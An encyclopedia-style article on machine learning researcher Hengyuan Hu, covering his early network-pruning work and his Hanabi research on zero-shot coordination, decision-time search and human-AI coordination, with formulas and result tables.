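# Hengyuan Hu: career and research, from Hanabi agents to robot learning

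## Education, posts and collaborators

Hengyuan Hu is a machine learning researcher and, as of August 2026, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University. His best-known work is on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. At Facebook AI Research, the research lab of what is now Meta, he and his colleagues built agents (programs that choose actions) for the game. Their early agents played very well with copies of themselves, and they later tried to build agents that could also play with unfamiliar partners. At Stanford he has turned to agents that follow instructions in ordinary language and robots that learn from human demonstrations.

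### Hong Kong and Carnegie Mellon

Hu's documented career begins in 2016 at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). *Network Trimming* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2016), written there, describes a way to shrink a neural network after training. Hu and Rui Peng did part of the work as interns at SenseTime, a computer vision company.

A neural network passes data through layers of small computing units called neurons, and in many networks a neuron that receives a negative total simply outputs zero. Hu and colleagues ran 50,000 images through VGG-16, a standard image classifier of the time, and counted how often each neuron did this:

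APoZ = (number of zero outputs) ÷ (N × M)

APoZ stands for "average percentage of zeros", N is the number of images, and M is the number of output values the neuron produces for each image. In VGG-16, 631 neurons scored above 90%. Such neurons pass almost nothing to the next layer, so the method removes them, retrains the smaller network from the remaining neurons' learned weights, and repeats. In a small digit classifier, the average share of zeros in the trimmed layer fell from 52% to 43% when the team kept the learned weights, but rose to 55% when the team retrained from scratch.

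After six rounds of trimming on two large layers, VGG-16 was 2.59 times smaller, and its top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the network's five best guesses) had risen from 88.44% to 89.79%. The compression is solid, but some of the accuracy gain may come from extra training. The untrimmed network has identical scores before and after fine-tuning, which suggests that only the trimmed networks were trained further.

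The HKUST author has the same name as the later Hanabi researcher, and the dates fit, but this is weak evidence that they are the same person. It is the least certain part of the chronology.

By November 2016 Hu was at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, which *Deep Restricted Boltzmann Networks* (2016) lists as his affiliation. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a simple model that learns to generate data such as images. It has one layer of visible units (the pixels) and one layer of hidden units, with connections between the layers but none within a layer. This restriction makes the model easy to train but limits what it can represent. Earlier researchers had stacked several machines into deeper models, sometimes training one layer at a time. The 2016 paper combined them into a multi-layer network and trained all the layers jointly. The network generated better images and learned better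 features than an ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine, and was nearly as efficient to train.

An affiliation line and a course project show that Hu studied at Carnegie Mellon, but not which degree he took. For a class on multimodal machine learning, Hu, Xiao and Huang rebuilt a published system for visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about a picture. Their version, *bottom-up-attention-vqa*, scored 63.58% on the validation questions, compared with 63.15% for the original, and trained in 40 to 50 minutes instead of 12 to 18 hours. The two ran on different graphics cards, so the speed-up can't all be attributed to the code. *Pythia v0.1* (2018), the paper on the winning entry to that year's visual question answering challenge, cites the students' code in a footnote where it describes a change that reduced computation.

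### Facebook AI Research

Hu began his Hanabi work at Facebook AI Research, where his papers started to appear in 2019. His recurring co-authors were Jakob Foerster, Adam Lerer and Noam Brown. Foerster studies how multiple learning agents come to cooperate and communicate. Lerer worked on both training and search for the Hanabi project. Brown had already co-created Pluribus, the first program to beat elite professionals at six-player poker.

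Hu and Foerster alone wrote the paper on the Simplified Action Decoder, a method for training Hanabi agents. Hu also co-wrote a paper with Lerer, Foerster and Brown on a method that lets a Hanabi agent look ahead during play. He worked with Lerer and Foerster on other-play (2020), and with Lerer, Foerster and Brown on off-belief learning (2021). Both methods train agents to cooperate with partners they have never met. Hu, Lerer and Brown were later part of the much larger team that built Cicero, Meta's 2022 agent for the negotiation game Diplomacy.

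Facebook AI (2019) announced in December that its Hanabi bot had achieved an average two-player score of 24.61 out of 25, up from 24.08 for the Simplified Action Decoder on its own. Experienced players who evaluated the bot judged it better than elite humans. In Fortune's *Facebook's A.I. masters the card game Hanabi* (2019), Lerer explained that training by trial and error gave the bots a "decent strategy", which search during play refined. Lerer also drew a comparison with self-driving cars, which have to make their intentions clear to other drivers and predict what those drivers will do.

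Facebook AI gave a broader reason for studying Hanabi. Most of the famous successes of game-playing programs came in games such as chess, Go and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Machines that work alongside people mostly share a goal with them, and the difficulty is in understanding one another. Much of Hu's later work addresses this problem, including work that doesn't involve card games.

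### Stanford

Hu listed a Stanford address by the time of the NeurIPS machine learning conference in late 2022. He belongs to ILIAD, the research group of Dorsa Sadigh, an associate professor of computer science. As of August 2026, Stanford ILIAD's *People* page lists him among the current doctoral students, with an interest in "human-AI collaboration and robotic manipulation in the real world". Sadigh describes her own focus there as algorithms for AI agents and autonomous systems that interact "safely and reliably" with other agents, including humans.

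Stanford ILIAD's publications page lists six papers by Hu from 2023 to 2026. The first, written with Sadigh alone, is about using language instructions to help agents coordinate with people. It is the closest to his Facebook work, and most of the later papers are about robots. Hu and Sadigh wrote a 2024 paper with Suvir Mirchandani, another of Sadigh's students, on combining imitation with trial-and-error learning. Hu and Priya Sundaresan share equal credit for a 2025 paper on robot imitation, and both worked on a 2026 paper about robots that move around while handling objects. Hu also contributed to a project on commonsense reasoning led by Minae Kwon. Another 2025 paper, with Aniket Das, Sadigh and Nima Anari, is about diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise over many steps, and how to run those steps in parallel.

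Several of these collaborators have since left the group. Kwon finished her doctorate in 2023 and went to Anthropic, and Sundaresan finished in 2026 and went to Google DeepMind. The group's publication list includes doctoral dissertations by Kwon and others but none by Hu, which is consistent with his being a current student.

### How Hanabi works

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one pile per colour in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card it places correctly, up to a maximum of 25.

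Players hold their cards facing outwards, so everyone except the holder can see them. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card, or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens. A hint names a colour or a number and identifies every matching card in one teammate's hand. Discarding a card or completing a pile restores one token. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that fits no pile. The game ends when the team has no lives left, when all five piles are complete, or one round after someone draws the last card.

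Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Hanabi. The red pile has reached 2, the blue pile has reached 1, and the others are empty. Alice can see that Bob holds a red 3, a blue 4, a white 4, a green 2 and a yellow 5. Only the red 3 is playable. She spends a token and says "red", pointing at that one card.

If Bob takes the hint literally, he learns little from it. Two red cards are on the table, and if he sees no others in Alice's hand or among the discards, his card could be any of the eight remaining: two 1s, one 2, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only the 3s are playable, so on a literal reading he has one chance in four of being right if he plays the card. If Alice had said "three" instead, his chance would have been one in five, since two of the ten 3s are red. With both hints, he would know the card is a red 3, but that would use two tokens. The team can't do this for every card, because a perfect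 two-player game leaves room for at most 30 hints, and 25 cards at two hints each would take 50.

Good players make up for the shortage by considering why a teammate chose a particular hint. Facebook AI explained that a player may take a colour hint to mean that the teammate wants that card played next, and can trust it because nobody in a cooperative game has a reason to mislead. *The Hanabi Challenge*, which proposed the game as a test for AI research, attributed the new problems it poses to this combination of pure cooperation and hidden information.

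### The terms that the research uses

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. In Hanabi, the natural reward is one point per correctly placed card. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed so far, including its partners' hints and plays.

Many of these agents learn a policy by way of Q-values. A Q-value estimates the total future reward that follows from taking an action in a given situation:

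Q(s, a) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here s is the situation as the agent knows it, a is the action, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Once the estimates are good, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. Later rewards matter when Bob considers playing his doubtful card. It might score a point at once, but a mistake would lose the team a life and perhaps a card it needs later.

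A belief is a probability distribution over what an agent cannot see, such as its own hand. With 25 kinds of card and five positions, a two-player hand has at most 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, possibilities, few enough for a computer to go through. When a partner acts, the agent can update its belief with Bayes' rule:

new belief in hand h ∝ old belief in h × probability that the partner would act this way if the hand were h

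The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If Bob knows that Alice gives a hint like this only for a playable card, he can rule out everything except the red 3, and its probability rises from one in four to certainty. If she is equally likely to give it for a red 3 or for a red 5 that she wants him to keep, the probability of a red 3 is two in three, because the deck has two red 3s and one red 5. So the same hint supports different beliefs, depending on the policy that Bob attributes to Alice.

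A convention is a meaning that partners attach to an action beyond what the rules give it. In Hanabi, "play the card I point at" is a convention. Human players learn conventions from each other, while agents that train together can settle on whatever works during training, including signals that no person would guess.

Imitation learning is another way to train a policy. The agent trains on recorded behaviour, usually human, such as Hanabi games or a person steering a robot arm. It learns to do what the people did in similar situations. This requires no reward, but an agent that only copies will also copy mistakes.

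Researchers test a team in two main ways. In self-play, the members are copies of one agent, or agents that trained together. In cross-play, they come from separate training runs and have had no chance to agree on conventions. For example, Alice may have learned that a colour hint means "play this", while Bob learned that it means "keep this". If Alice hints at Bob's red 3 to get him to play it, he keeps it and the hint is wasted. The reverse is worse. If Alice hints at the red 5 to get Bob to keep it, he plays it too early, and the team loses a life and the only red 5 in the deck, so it can no longer score more than 24. Each agent could still be close to perfect with copies of itself. The 24.61 that Facebook AI announced in 2019 was a self-play score, as were all the Hanabi results it published that December. Facebook AI had tried the bots with human partners only informally, and described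 coordination with unfamiliar agents as a problem it still hoped to explore.

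## Cooperating with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi

### The Simplified Action Decoder

An agent that learns by trial and error has to make some random moves to discover better ones. In Hanabi these moves are especially harmful because partners draw conclusions from everything a player does. If Alice sometimes hints at random, Bob can't tell a deliberate hint from an experiment, and they will struggle to agree on any signal. In *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Foerster (2019) proposed a simple way around this problem.

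Many agents explore with an ε-greedy rule, which picks a random move with probability ε and otherwise picks the greedy move, the one with the highest Q-value. Two-player Hanabi has 20 possible moves. Suppose ε is 0.1 and Alice's greedy policy gives a certain hint only when Bob holds one particular card. She then gives the hint with probability 0.905 if he holds the card and 0.005 if he doesn't. If Bob thought beforehand that he had a 25% chance of holding the card, Bayes' rule raises that to 98% after the hint. If he started at 1%, it rises only to 65%. Random moves therefore do the most harm to surprising hints, and those hints are often worth giving.

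During training with the Simplified Action Decoder, an agent selects two moves each turn, an exploratory one and the greedy one. It plays only the exploratory move, but its partners see both, so they can learn what greedy moves mean while the agent still explores. After training, agents stop exploring and play the greedy move, so their partners no longer need to see it separately.

The method's gains in self-play varied with the number of players. Over 13 training runs, it averaged 23.87 with two players, against 23.83 for the same agent without the extra input. With five players the scores were 22.06 and 21.18, and with three players the method brought no gain. Hu and Foerster also tried an auxiliary task, in which the agent learns to predict hidden facts about its own cards. This raised the best two-player agent's score to 24.08, with a perfect score in 56% of games, but lowered the average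 with three or more players.

A year later, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 of these agents separately, with four network designs and three random seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with each other. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Teams that make such mistakes soon run out of lives and then score zero under the scoring usually used in this research.

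The drop in score in cross-play, which self-play scores do not measure, was smaller for some agents. Agents with the auxiliary task averaged 17.65 in cross-play, and one published agent, which the team picked for its good cross-play, scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed.

### Zero-shot coordination and other-play

The 2020 paper turned this failure into a research problem, which it named zero-shot coordination. Several designers must each build an agent for a cooperative game that they don't know in advance. They may agree on a learning algorithm, but not on the strategies that it produces, and they have no shared names for the game's actions and observations. Each designer trains a complete team alone and keeps one member of it. The members they keep then play together, with no practice games. The task is to find the algorithm that gives these mixed teams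 the highest expected score. For two players, that means maximising

average of J(π₁ from run A, π₂ from run B)

where J is a team's expected total reward, π₁ and π₂ are the policies of the two players, and A and B are independent training runs.

Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂) within a single run, so it will happily use a convention that no other run shares. Other-play changes what the agents train for:

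J_OP(π) = average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here φ is a symmetry of the game, meaning a relabelling of its states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. For Hanabi, the team used the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. In each training game, each agent sees the colours under its own random relabelling. The game translates between them, so a colour hint still identifies the right cards. But a private rule such as "blue means discard your first card" stops working if one agent's blue is its partner's red, so training doesn't reward the agents for learning it.

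Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they get a reward of 1.0 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they get nothing. A team trained through self-play settles on one of the nine and gets 1.0. A separately trained team will have settled on the same lever about one time in nine, so the expected reward in cross-play, which pairs agents from different teams, is about 0.11.

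Other-play averages over relabellings that shuffle the nine identical levers among themselves, so pulling any one of them earns only 0.11 in training too. No relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one with that reward, so pulling it earns 0.9 every time. Other-play therefore chooses the 0.9 lever, which self-play would never choose, and its agents still earned the full 0.9 when the team paired them with unfamiliar partners.

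In Hanabi, other-play raised the cross-play score of the plain Simplified Action Decoder from 2.52 to 15.32, and that of the version with the auxiliary task from 17.65 to 22.07. Self-play scores hardly changed. The auxiliary task alone raised the cross-play score slightly more than other-play alone did, perhaps because it pushes agents to act on facts about the cards. Other-play does not stop agents from learning conventions that treat all colours alike, because relabelling the colours leaves those conventions unchanged. One agent learned that any colour hint means "play your fifth card".

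The team also ran a small test with 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, in random order and without knowing how either worked. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play bot. Teams that ran out of lives kept their points. Two different people played each deck, one with each bot. The other-play bot did better on 15 decks, worse on three and the same on two. If the bots were equally good, a result this lopsided would come up about once in 250 tries.

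The difference is too large to be explained by luck, but it's less clear how much of it other-play caused, because the self-play bot was an existing download and the other-play bot came from new training runs. An earlier hand-coded bot, designed to play well with people, had also averaged about 15 points.

### An objection to other-play

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play was the best possible algorithm for the problem they had posed. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed that the proof has a gap because it assumes that only one policy maximises the other-play objective. When several do, separate training runs may find different policies, which may not work together.

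Their counterexample is another lever game, with two levers and two rounds. The players earn 1 in each round if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round they see what the other did. In the first round they can only guess. If they happen to match, two plans are equally good for the second round: both repeat their choice, or both switch. Either plan earns a total of 0.5 on average, and other-play doesn't determine which to choose. But if one player repeats and the other switches after a match, they fail to match in the second round, and the average total falls to −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same fault may explain part of the gap of more than eight points between self-play and cross-play scores for the plain version of other-play in Hanabi.

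Their remedy is other-play with tie-breaking, in which each designer trains several policies and keeps the one that scores highest on a function shared by all designers. In the experiments, this function was a neural network with fixed random weights that turned records of play into numbers. They proved that the method is optimal for a precisely defined version of the problem, and it came close to the best possible cross-play in two small games.

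They were not satisfied with this solution, though, because a shared random ranking is itself an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. They concluded that if such a trick is optimal, the problem has been defined wrongly. They proposed that designers should be allowed to share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds, though they admitted that nobody can say exactly where an idea ends and an implementation detail begins.

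This matters because researchers nearly always test these methods by pairing runs of one program. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether that is good enough for other-play. They built 22 versions of it for Yokai, a cooperative game that other researchers had recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, varying details such as the network design and the learning-rate schedule. They dropped 11 versions that played badly even with themselves. The rest averaged 4.89 points with other runs of the same version and 4.85 with runs of different versions. The small gap is reassuring, but the same group wrote every version, and versions from independent teams would probably differ more.

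### Off-belief learning

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it prevents only the conventions that break them. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) addressed the source of conventions by controlling what an agent may infer from its partners' past moves.

The method starts from a fixed policy π₀ and computes a new policy π₁. At each turn, the agent works out its belief about the hidden cards as if π₀ had made every move so far. It then values each action on the assumption that everyone will follow π₁ from now on:

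Q(a) = average over hidden cards, drawn from the π₀ belief, of (reward for a + value of continuing with π₁)

The agent picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where the temperature T sets how strongly it favours the best one. Off-belief learning treats the past and the future differently, and it gets its name because the agent's beliefs don't match the way its partners actually play.

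Read literally, Alice's earlier hint of "red" gives Bob a one-in-four chance of holding a playable card. At the first level, π₀ moves at random. A random player is as likely to say "red" when the card is a 1 as when it is a 3, so this factor in Bayes' rule is the same for every red card and cancels out. Bob's odds stay at one in four, so he doesn't risk playing the card. He still knows that it is red, because the rules guarantee that the hint is true however Alice chose it. A second hint of "three" would let him play it.

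Alice can rely on her future partner to act sensibly on facts, so she learns to give him facts he can use. Hu and colleagues call the result an optimal grounded policy, which is the best way to play when players infer nothing from a move beyond its literal content.

Hu and his colleagues compared off-belief learning with older methods in a toy game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on as a signal, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or quit for 1 point. Agents trained by self-play used the light, and scored 10 or −10 with strangers depending on whether they had picked the same code. An agent trained to be the best partner for a random player quit, since a random Bob would waste the information. The off-belief learning agent gave up 5 points to show Bob the animal, and reliably scored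 5.

At the second level, the first-level policy replaces π₀. Bob now assumes the "red" hint comes from someone trying to share useful facts, so he infers that the card is more likely to matter. The third level builds on the second in the same way. Conventions reappear, but each develops from the level below rather than from chance events in a training run.

The central theorem is that the method has exactly one result for any starting policy π₀ and any temperature T above zero. This follows from working backward from the end of the game. At the last move, no later play can affect an action's value, and π₀ fixes the belief, so the value of every action is fixed. The temperature rule turns these values into one set of probabilities, even when two actions tie. Once the policy for the last move is fixed, the same reasoning fixes the policy for the move before it, and so on back to the start.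 Two designers who choose the same π₀ and T will therefore end up with matching agents.

The theorem applies only if the game has a limited length, players take turns, and the computation is exact. Designers can convert a game with simultaneous moves by putting the moves in order, but the order they choose may change the answer. Exact computation is not feasible for a game as large as Hanabi.

The practical version approximates it with two neural networks. A belief model learns from games played by π₀ to predict a player's hidden hand, card by card, and a second network estimates Q-values. To train the second network, the agents play real games with their current policy. Letting π₀ play up to some point before π₁ takes over would be simpler, but random play rarely reaches the positions that matter in good play. At every turn, the agents branch off into what the paper calls a fictitious transition.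 The program draws a hand from the belief model, swaps it in for the real one, applies the agent's action and lets the partner reply. The training target is the rewards from this imagined exchange plus the estimated value of the position that follows.

Hu and colleagues report these average scores for two-player games. Clone Bot is a model trained to imitate human players, using games from an online board game site.

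| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

At level 1, a team can score almost 21 points without any conventions, and it scores higher with the human-like Clone Bot than other-play does. Most of the improvement with Clone Bot comes by level 2. Higher levels don't help with every partner. With a bot that signals playable cards by number, the score fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4, while with a bot that prefers colours it kept rising, to 21.78.

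Clone Bot is also only a stand-in for people. In three-player games it averaged 17.46 with copies of itself, so its own mistakes probably account for some of the lost points. The team expected off-belief learning to do better than other-play when paired with real players, but didn't test this. They also pointed out that people adapt to a partner during a game, which their agents were not designed to do.

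### K-level reasoning, trajectory diversity and off-team learning

Hu co-wrote three more papers on the same problem. In k-level reasoning, which comes from behavioural economics, a level-1 player gives the best response to a random player, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on. The other-play team had tried it in Hanabi and failed. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Cui, Hu and colleagues got it to work by training all the levels at once instead of one after another. Each level's partner then keeps changing during training, so the level can't adapt to the quirks of a finished partner. This raised the cross-play score from 17.17 to 22.14, and an extra agent that learned to play with every level reached 23.29.

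That agent scored 16.59 with Clone Bot, which Cui and colleagues describe as a new best. They list off-belief learning at 16.00, but the original off-belief learning paper gives 16.76, so the two methods perform about equally well. K-level reasoning has the practical advantage of needing neither a list of symmetries nor a simulator that can restart from an imagined hand.

A self-play agent meets only the situations that its own way of playing creates. *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), by Lupu, Cui, Hu and Foerster, addresses this with a method that trains a population of agents and rewards them for playing out their games in different ways. Another agent learns to cooperate with all of them, which prepares it for a wider range of unfamiliar partners.

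*Off-Team Learning* (2022), by Cui, Hu, Lupu, Sokota and Foerster, addresses a weakness in off-belief learning. The belief model learns from games played by the lower-level policy, but the new policy reaches positions that are rare in those games, where the model's guesses are poor. Off-team learning gives more weight in training to the positions that a different team would reach. This raised the two-player cross-play score to 24.30.

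### Where Hanabi coordination stands now

A much simpler method has since beaten that score. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses independent PPO, a standard algorithm in which each agent adjusts its own policy towards actions that earned more reward. The algorithm includes a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the choice of action. Raising the weight of this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average score of separately trained pairs from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play slipped only from 24.51 to 24.48. After training, the agents drop the randomness and always take their most probable action.

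The bonus works because it discourages an agent from committing early to one of several equivalent conventions. Forkel and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which respects all the game's symmetries. Unlike other-play, this method doesn't need a list of the symmetries in advance. Their own version of off-belief learning scored 24.30 after six levels, but each run took more than 240 hours on one graphics card, compared with just over 40 for the simpler method.

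Two-player cross-play scores in Hanabi are close to the ceiling, which is a little under 25 because some decks are unwinnable. Specialised algorithms weren't needed to get there, but they aren't obsolete. In Yokai, the bonus closed the gap between self-play and cross-play only when it was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well. It also failed in a version of the cat-and-dog game where showing Bob the animal costs 8 points. Alice quit for 1 point, although showing him would have earned 2 overall.

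Researchers still use Hu's methods as baselines. Forkel and colleagues compared their results with off-belief and off-team learning, and Wolski and colleagues re-examined other-play. But the harder test now is playing with partners that weren't trained the same way. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides stand-ins for human players, built from more than 100,000 human games, and a public leaderboard. Its baselines include zero-shot coordination methods and an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1.

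Language models use human conventions, which can cause a new kind of failure. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small Hanabi game, with three colours and three numbers, between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2. GPT 5.2 held a playable red 1 and a useless spare yellow 1 that had already been hinted. Gemini hinted "one" again to point out the red card. Many human players follow a convention that a hinted card is always one the team will eventually play, so GPT 5.2 treated both cards as playable. It chose the older card, the yellow 1, when the team had only one life.

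## Searching during play and staying close to human behaviour

The methods in the previous section improve the agent only during training. During a game, the agent just plays the move its policy favours, and a policy that has to cover every possible game will be slightly wrong in many positions. A program can correct some of these errors by searching ahead from the current position, as chess and Go programs do. Hu worked on this decision-time search throughout his Hanabi years, at first to raise self-play scores and later to help agents play better with people.

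### Search with an agreed policy

In *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (2019), Lerer, Hu and colleagues start from a policy that all the players have agreed on, called the blueprint. In the simplest version of SPARTA, their search method, only one player, Alice, searches, while her partner, Bob, follows the blueprint. Alice lists every hand she might be holding. Bob can see her cards and she knows his policy, so after each of his moves she rules out the hands that would have led him to move differently.

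On her turn, Alice tests each legal action in simulation. The program draws a hand from her list, makes the move, and finishes the game with both players following the blueprint. It repeats this at least 100 times per action, stops simulating actions that are clearly behind, and averages the final scores. Alice departs from the blueprint only if another action scores more than 0.05 points higher on average than the blueprint's choice, since a smaller gain may be noise.

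Lerer and colleagues proved a limit on how much harm this can do:

expected score with search ≥ blueprint score − 2TΔ|A| ÷ √N

T is the maximum number of turns, Δ the range of possible scores, |A| the number of actions and N the number of simulations per turn. The bound on the loss approaches zero as N grows, but it is very loose. For a 60-turn game with 20 actions and 10,000 simulations per turn, it allows a loss of 600 points when the maximum score is 25. The evidence that search helps in practice therefore comes from the experiments.

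If Bob searches too, Alice's list becomes unreliable. She crosses out hands on the assumption that he follows the blueprint, so when he departs from it she may cross out the hand she holds. The team tested this with SmartBot, a hand-coded agent that averages 22.99 when it plays with itself. When both players searched independently and departed from the blueprint for any gain, the score fell to about 14. With the best settings it reached 24.18, just below the 24.21 it reached when only one player searched.

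Bob solves this by repeating Alice's search. He doesn't know his own cards, which she can see, so he runs her search once for every hand he might hold, using the same random numbers. He then keeps only the hands for which the search produces the move she made. There can be nearly 10 million possible hands at the start of a game, so the players agree on a limit and postpone the calculation until later hints bring the number below it. Bob plays the blueprint in the meantime. With a limit of 10,000 hands, the SmartBot team could search on 86% of turns instead of 50%, but it needed about 1,000 times as many simulations.

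Search by one player raised the Simplified Action Decoder's two-player score from 24.08 to 24.53, and search by both raised it to 24.61, the score Facebook AI announced in 2019. The share of perfect games rose from 56.1% to 71.1% and then 75.5%. With one player searching, SmartBot also outscored the Simplified Action Decoder without search, so search could make up for a weaker policy. But the method requires exact knowledge of the partner's policy. Lerer and colleagues thought this requirement reasonable for self-driving cars from one company or robots in one factory, and left cases of imperfect knowledge to future work.

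### Learned Belief Search

Keeping an exact list of hands also takes a lot of computation. In *Learned Belief Search*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) replaced the list with a learned belief model like the one in off-belief learning. They saved more time by stopping each simulation after a fixed number of moves and using the blueprint's Q-values to estimate the rest. They also redesigned the blueprint network to store only public information in its memory, so the program doesn't have to replay the game from the beginning for each possible hand.

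| Search by one player | Average score | Time per game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.08 | under 1 second |
| Learned beliefs, 1-move simulations | 24.26 | 6 seconds |
| Learned beliefs, 16-move simulations | 24.48 | 47 seconds |
| Exact beliefs (SPARTA) | 24.52 | 215 seconds |

On average across blueprints from three stages of training, the 16-move version kept 91% of the gain from exact search and ran 4.6 times faster. The one-move version kept 55% and ran 35.8 times faster. The learned version's computational advantage grows with the amount of hidden information. With six cards per player, exact search took 1,747 seconds per game and the learned version took 42. With seven, exact search ran out of memory, while the learned version still raised the score from 23.67 to 24.26.

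Simulating to the end of the game gave a slightly lower score than stopping after 16 moves. Hu and colleagues suspect that the longer simulations steer play towards positions the blueprint rarely reached in training, where the belief model is less accurate. This weakness matters because search is useful partly for finding good moves that the blueprint overlooked.

Hu also co-wrote *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021), whose method instead continues training the blueprint during the game, on the current position. It can look three moves ahead in 88 seconds per move. It beat SPARTA in standard Hanabi, and by a wider margin in a harder version with two hint tokens.

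### A rule for staying near human play

These searches assume a partner who plays the blueprint. A human partner doesn't, and may be baffled by a move that is strong only if both players understand it the same way. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, dealt with this by making search pay a price for moving away from human behaviour. Their method, piKL, chooses actions by this rule:

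π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ is a policy copied from human games, Q(a) is the value that search estimates for action a, and λ sets how closely the result π follows τ. The rule gives the policy with the highest value of

(average Q under π) − λ × (KL divergence of π from τ)

where the KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match.

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 80% of the time and the second 20%, and search gives the actions Q-values of 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.8 × e¹ ≈ 2.17 and 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48, so the first action's probability falls to about 60%. With λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.8 × e² ≈ 5.91 and 0.2 × e⁴ ≈ 10.92, so it falls to about 35%. A very large λ would leave the human probabilities almost unchanged. If people never choose an action, its probability stays at zero however high its Q-value.

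In chess and Go, this kind of search predicted human moves slightly better than imitation alone and won more than 85% of games against the imitation policy. In a version of Diplomacy without messages, it predicted human moves as accurately as imitation and scored 1.4 times as high. Hu was the primary researcher for the Hanabi part. The scores below are for games in which both players searched independently and always took the action the rule rated highest.

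| Policy | Human moves predicted | Self-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.63% | 19.72 |
| piKL, λ = 2 | 62.44% | 22.93 |
| piKL, λ = 1 | 60.22% | 23.39 |
| piKL, λ = 0.5 | 56.04% | 23.72 |
| Search without the human policy (λ = 0) | 25.30% | 19.98 |

At λ = 2, the agent gains more than three points and loses about one percentage point of accuracy. Much of the gain comes from avoiding blunders that the imitation policy copied from people. The rule also reduces SPARTA's problem with two searchers. Each player still wrongly assumes that the other isn't searching, but both stay close enough to the same human policy that the assumption is nearly true.

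### The 2022 tests with human players

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the rule in three stages to build piKL3, an agent for human partners.

They first trained a model of human players on about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. They filtered out no games, and the average score in the training set was 15.88. A policy that only copies these players is weaker than the best of them, so the team used piKL to generate another 250,000 games, with λ varying around 1, 2, 5 and 10 to represent different levels of skill, and trained a new model on them. This model scored from 21.81 at the weakest setting to 22.66 at the strongest when playing with itself.

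Next they trained a best response to the model, a policy that scores as high as possible with that partner. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find odd moves that exploit a flaw in the model and would confuse a person. To discourage this, the team had the agent choose the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log τ(a) during training. With λ at 0.1, the human model mainly affects the choice between moves of similar value.

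The last stage runs during the game. Real players create situations that never came up in training, where the network may make serious mistakes. The agent therefore checks its moves with Learned Belief Search, using λ = 2 and its own trained policy as τ, so that it departs from that policy only when the search rates another move much higher. A learned belief model is essential because one unexpected human move can rule out every hand on an exact list.

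The comparison agent was a best response to plain imitation, without the rule or the search. The first experiment had 56 volunteers, recruited from board game forums, social media and Discord. Each played one game with this agent, one with piKL3 and one with a human expert with more than 500 hours of Hanabi experience. The partners came in random order, under usernames that did not identify them, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed would not reveal that they were agents. Teams that lost all their lives scored zero.

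| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the comparison agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

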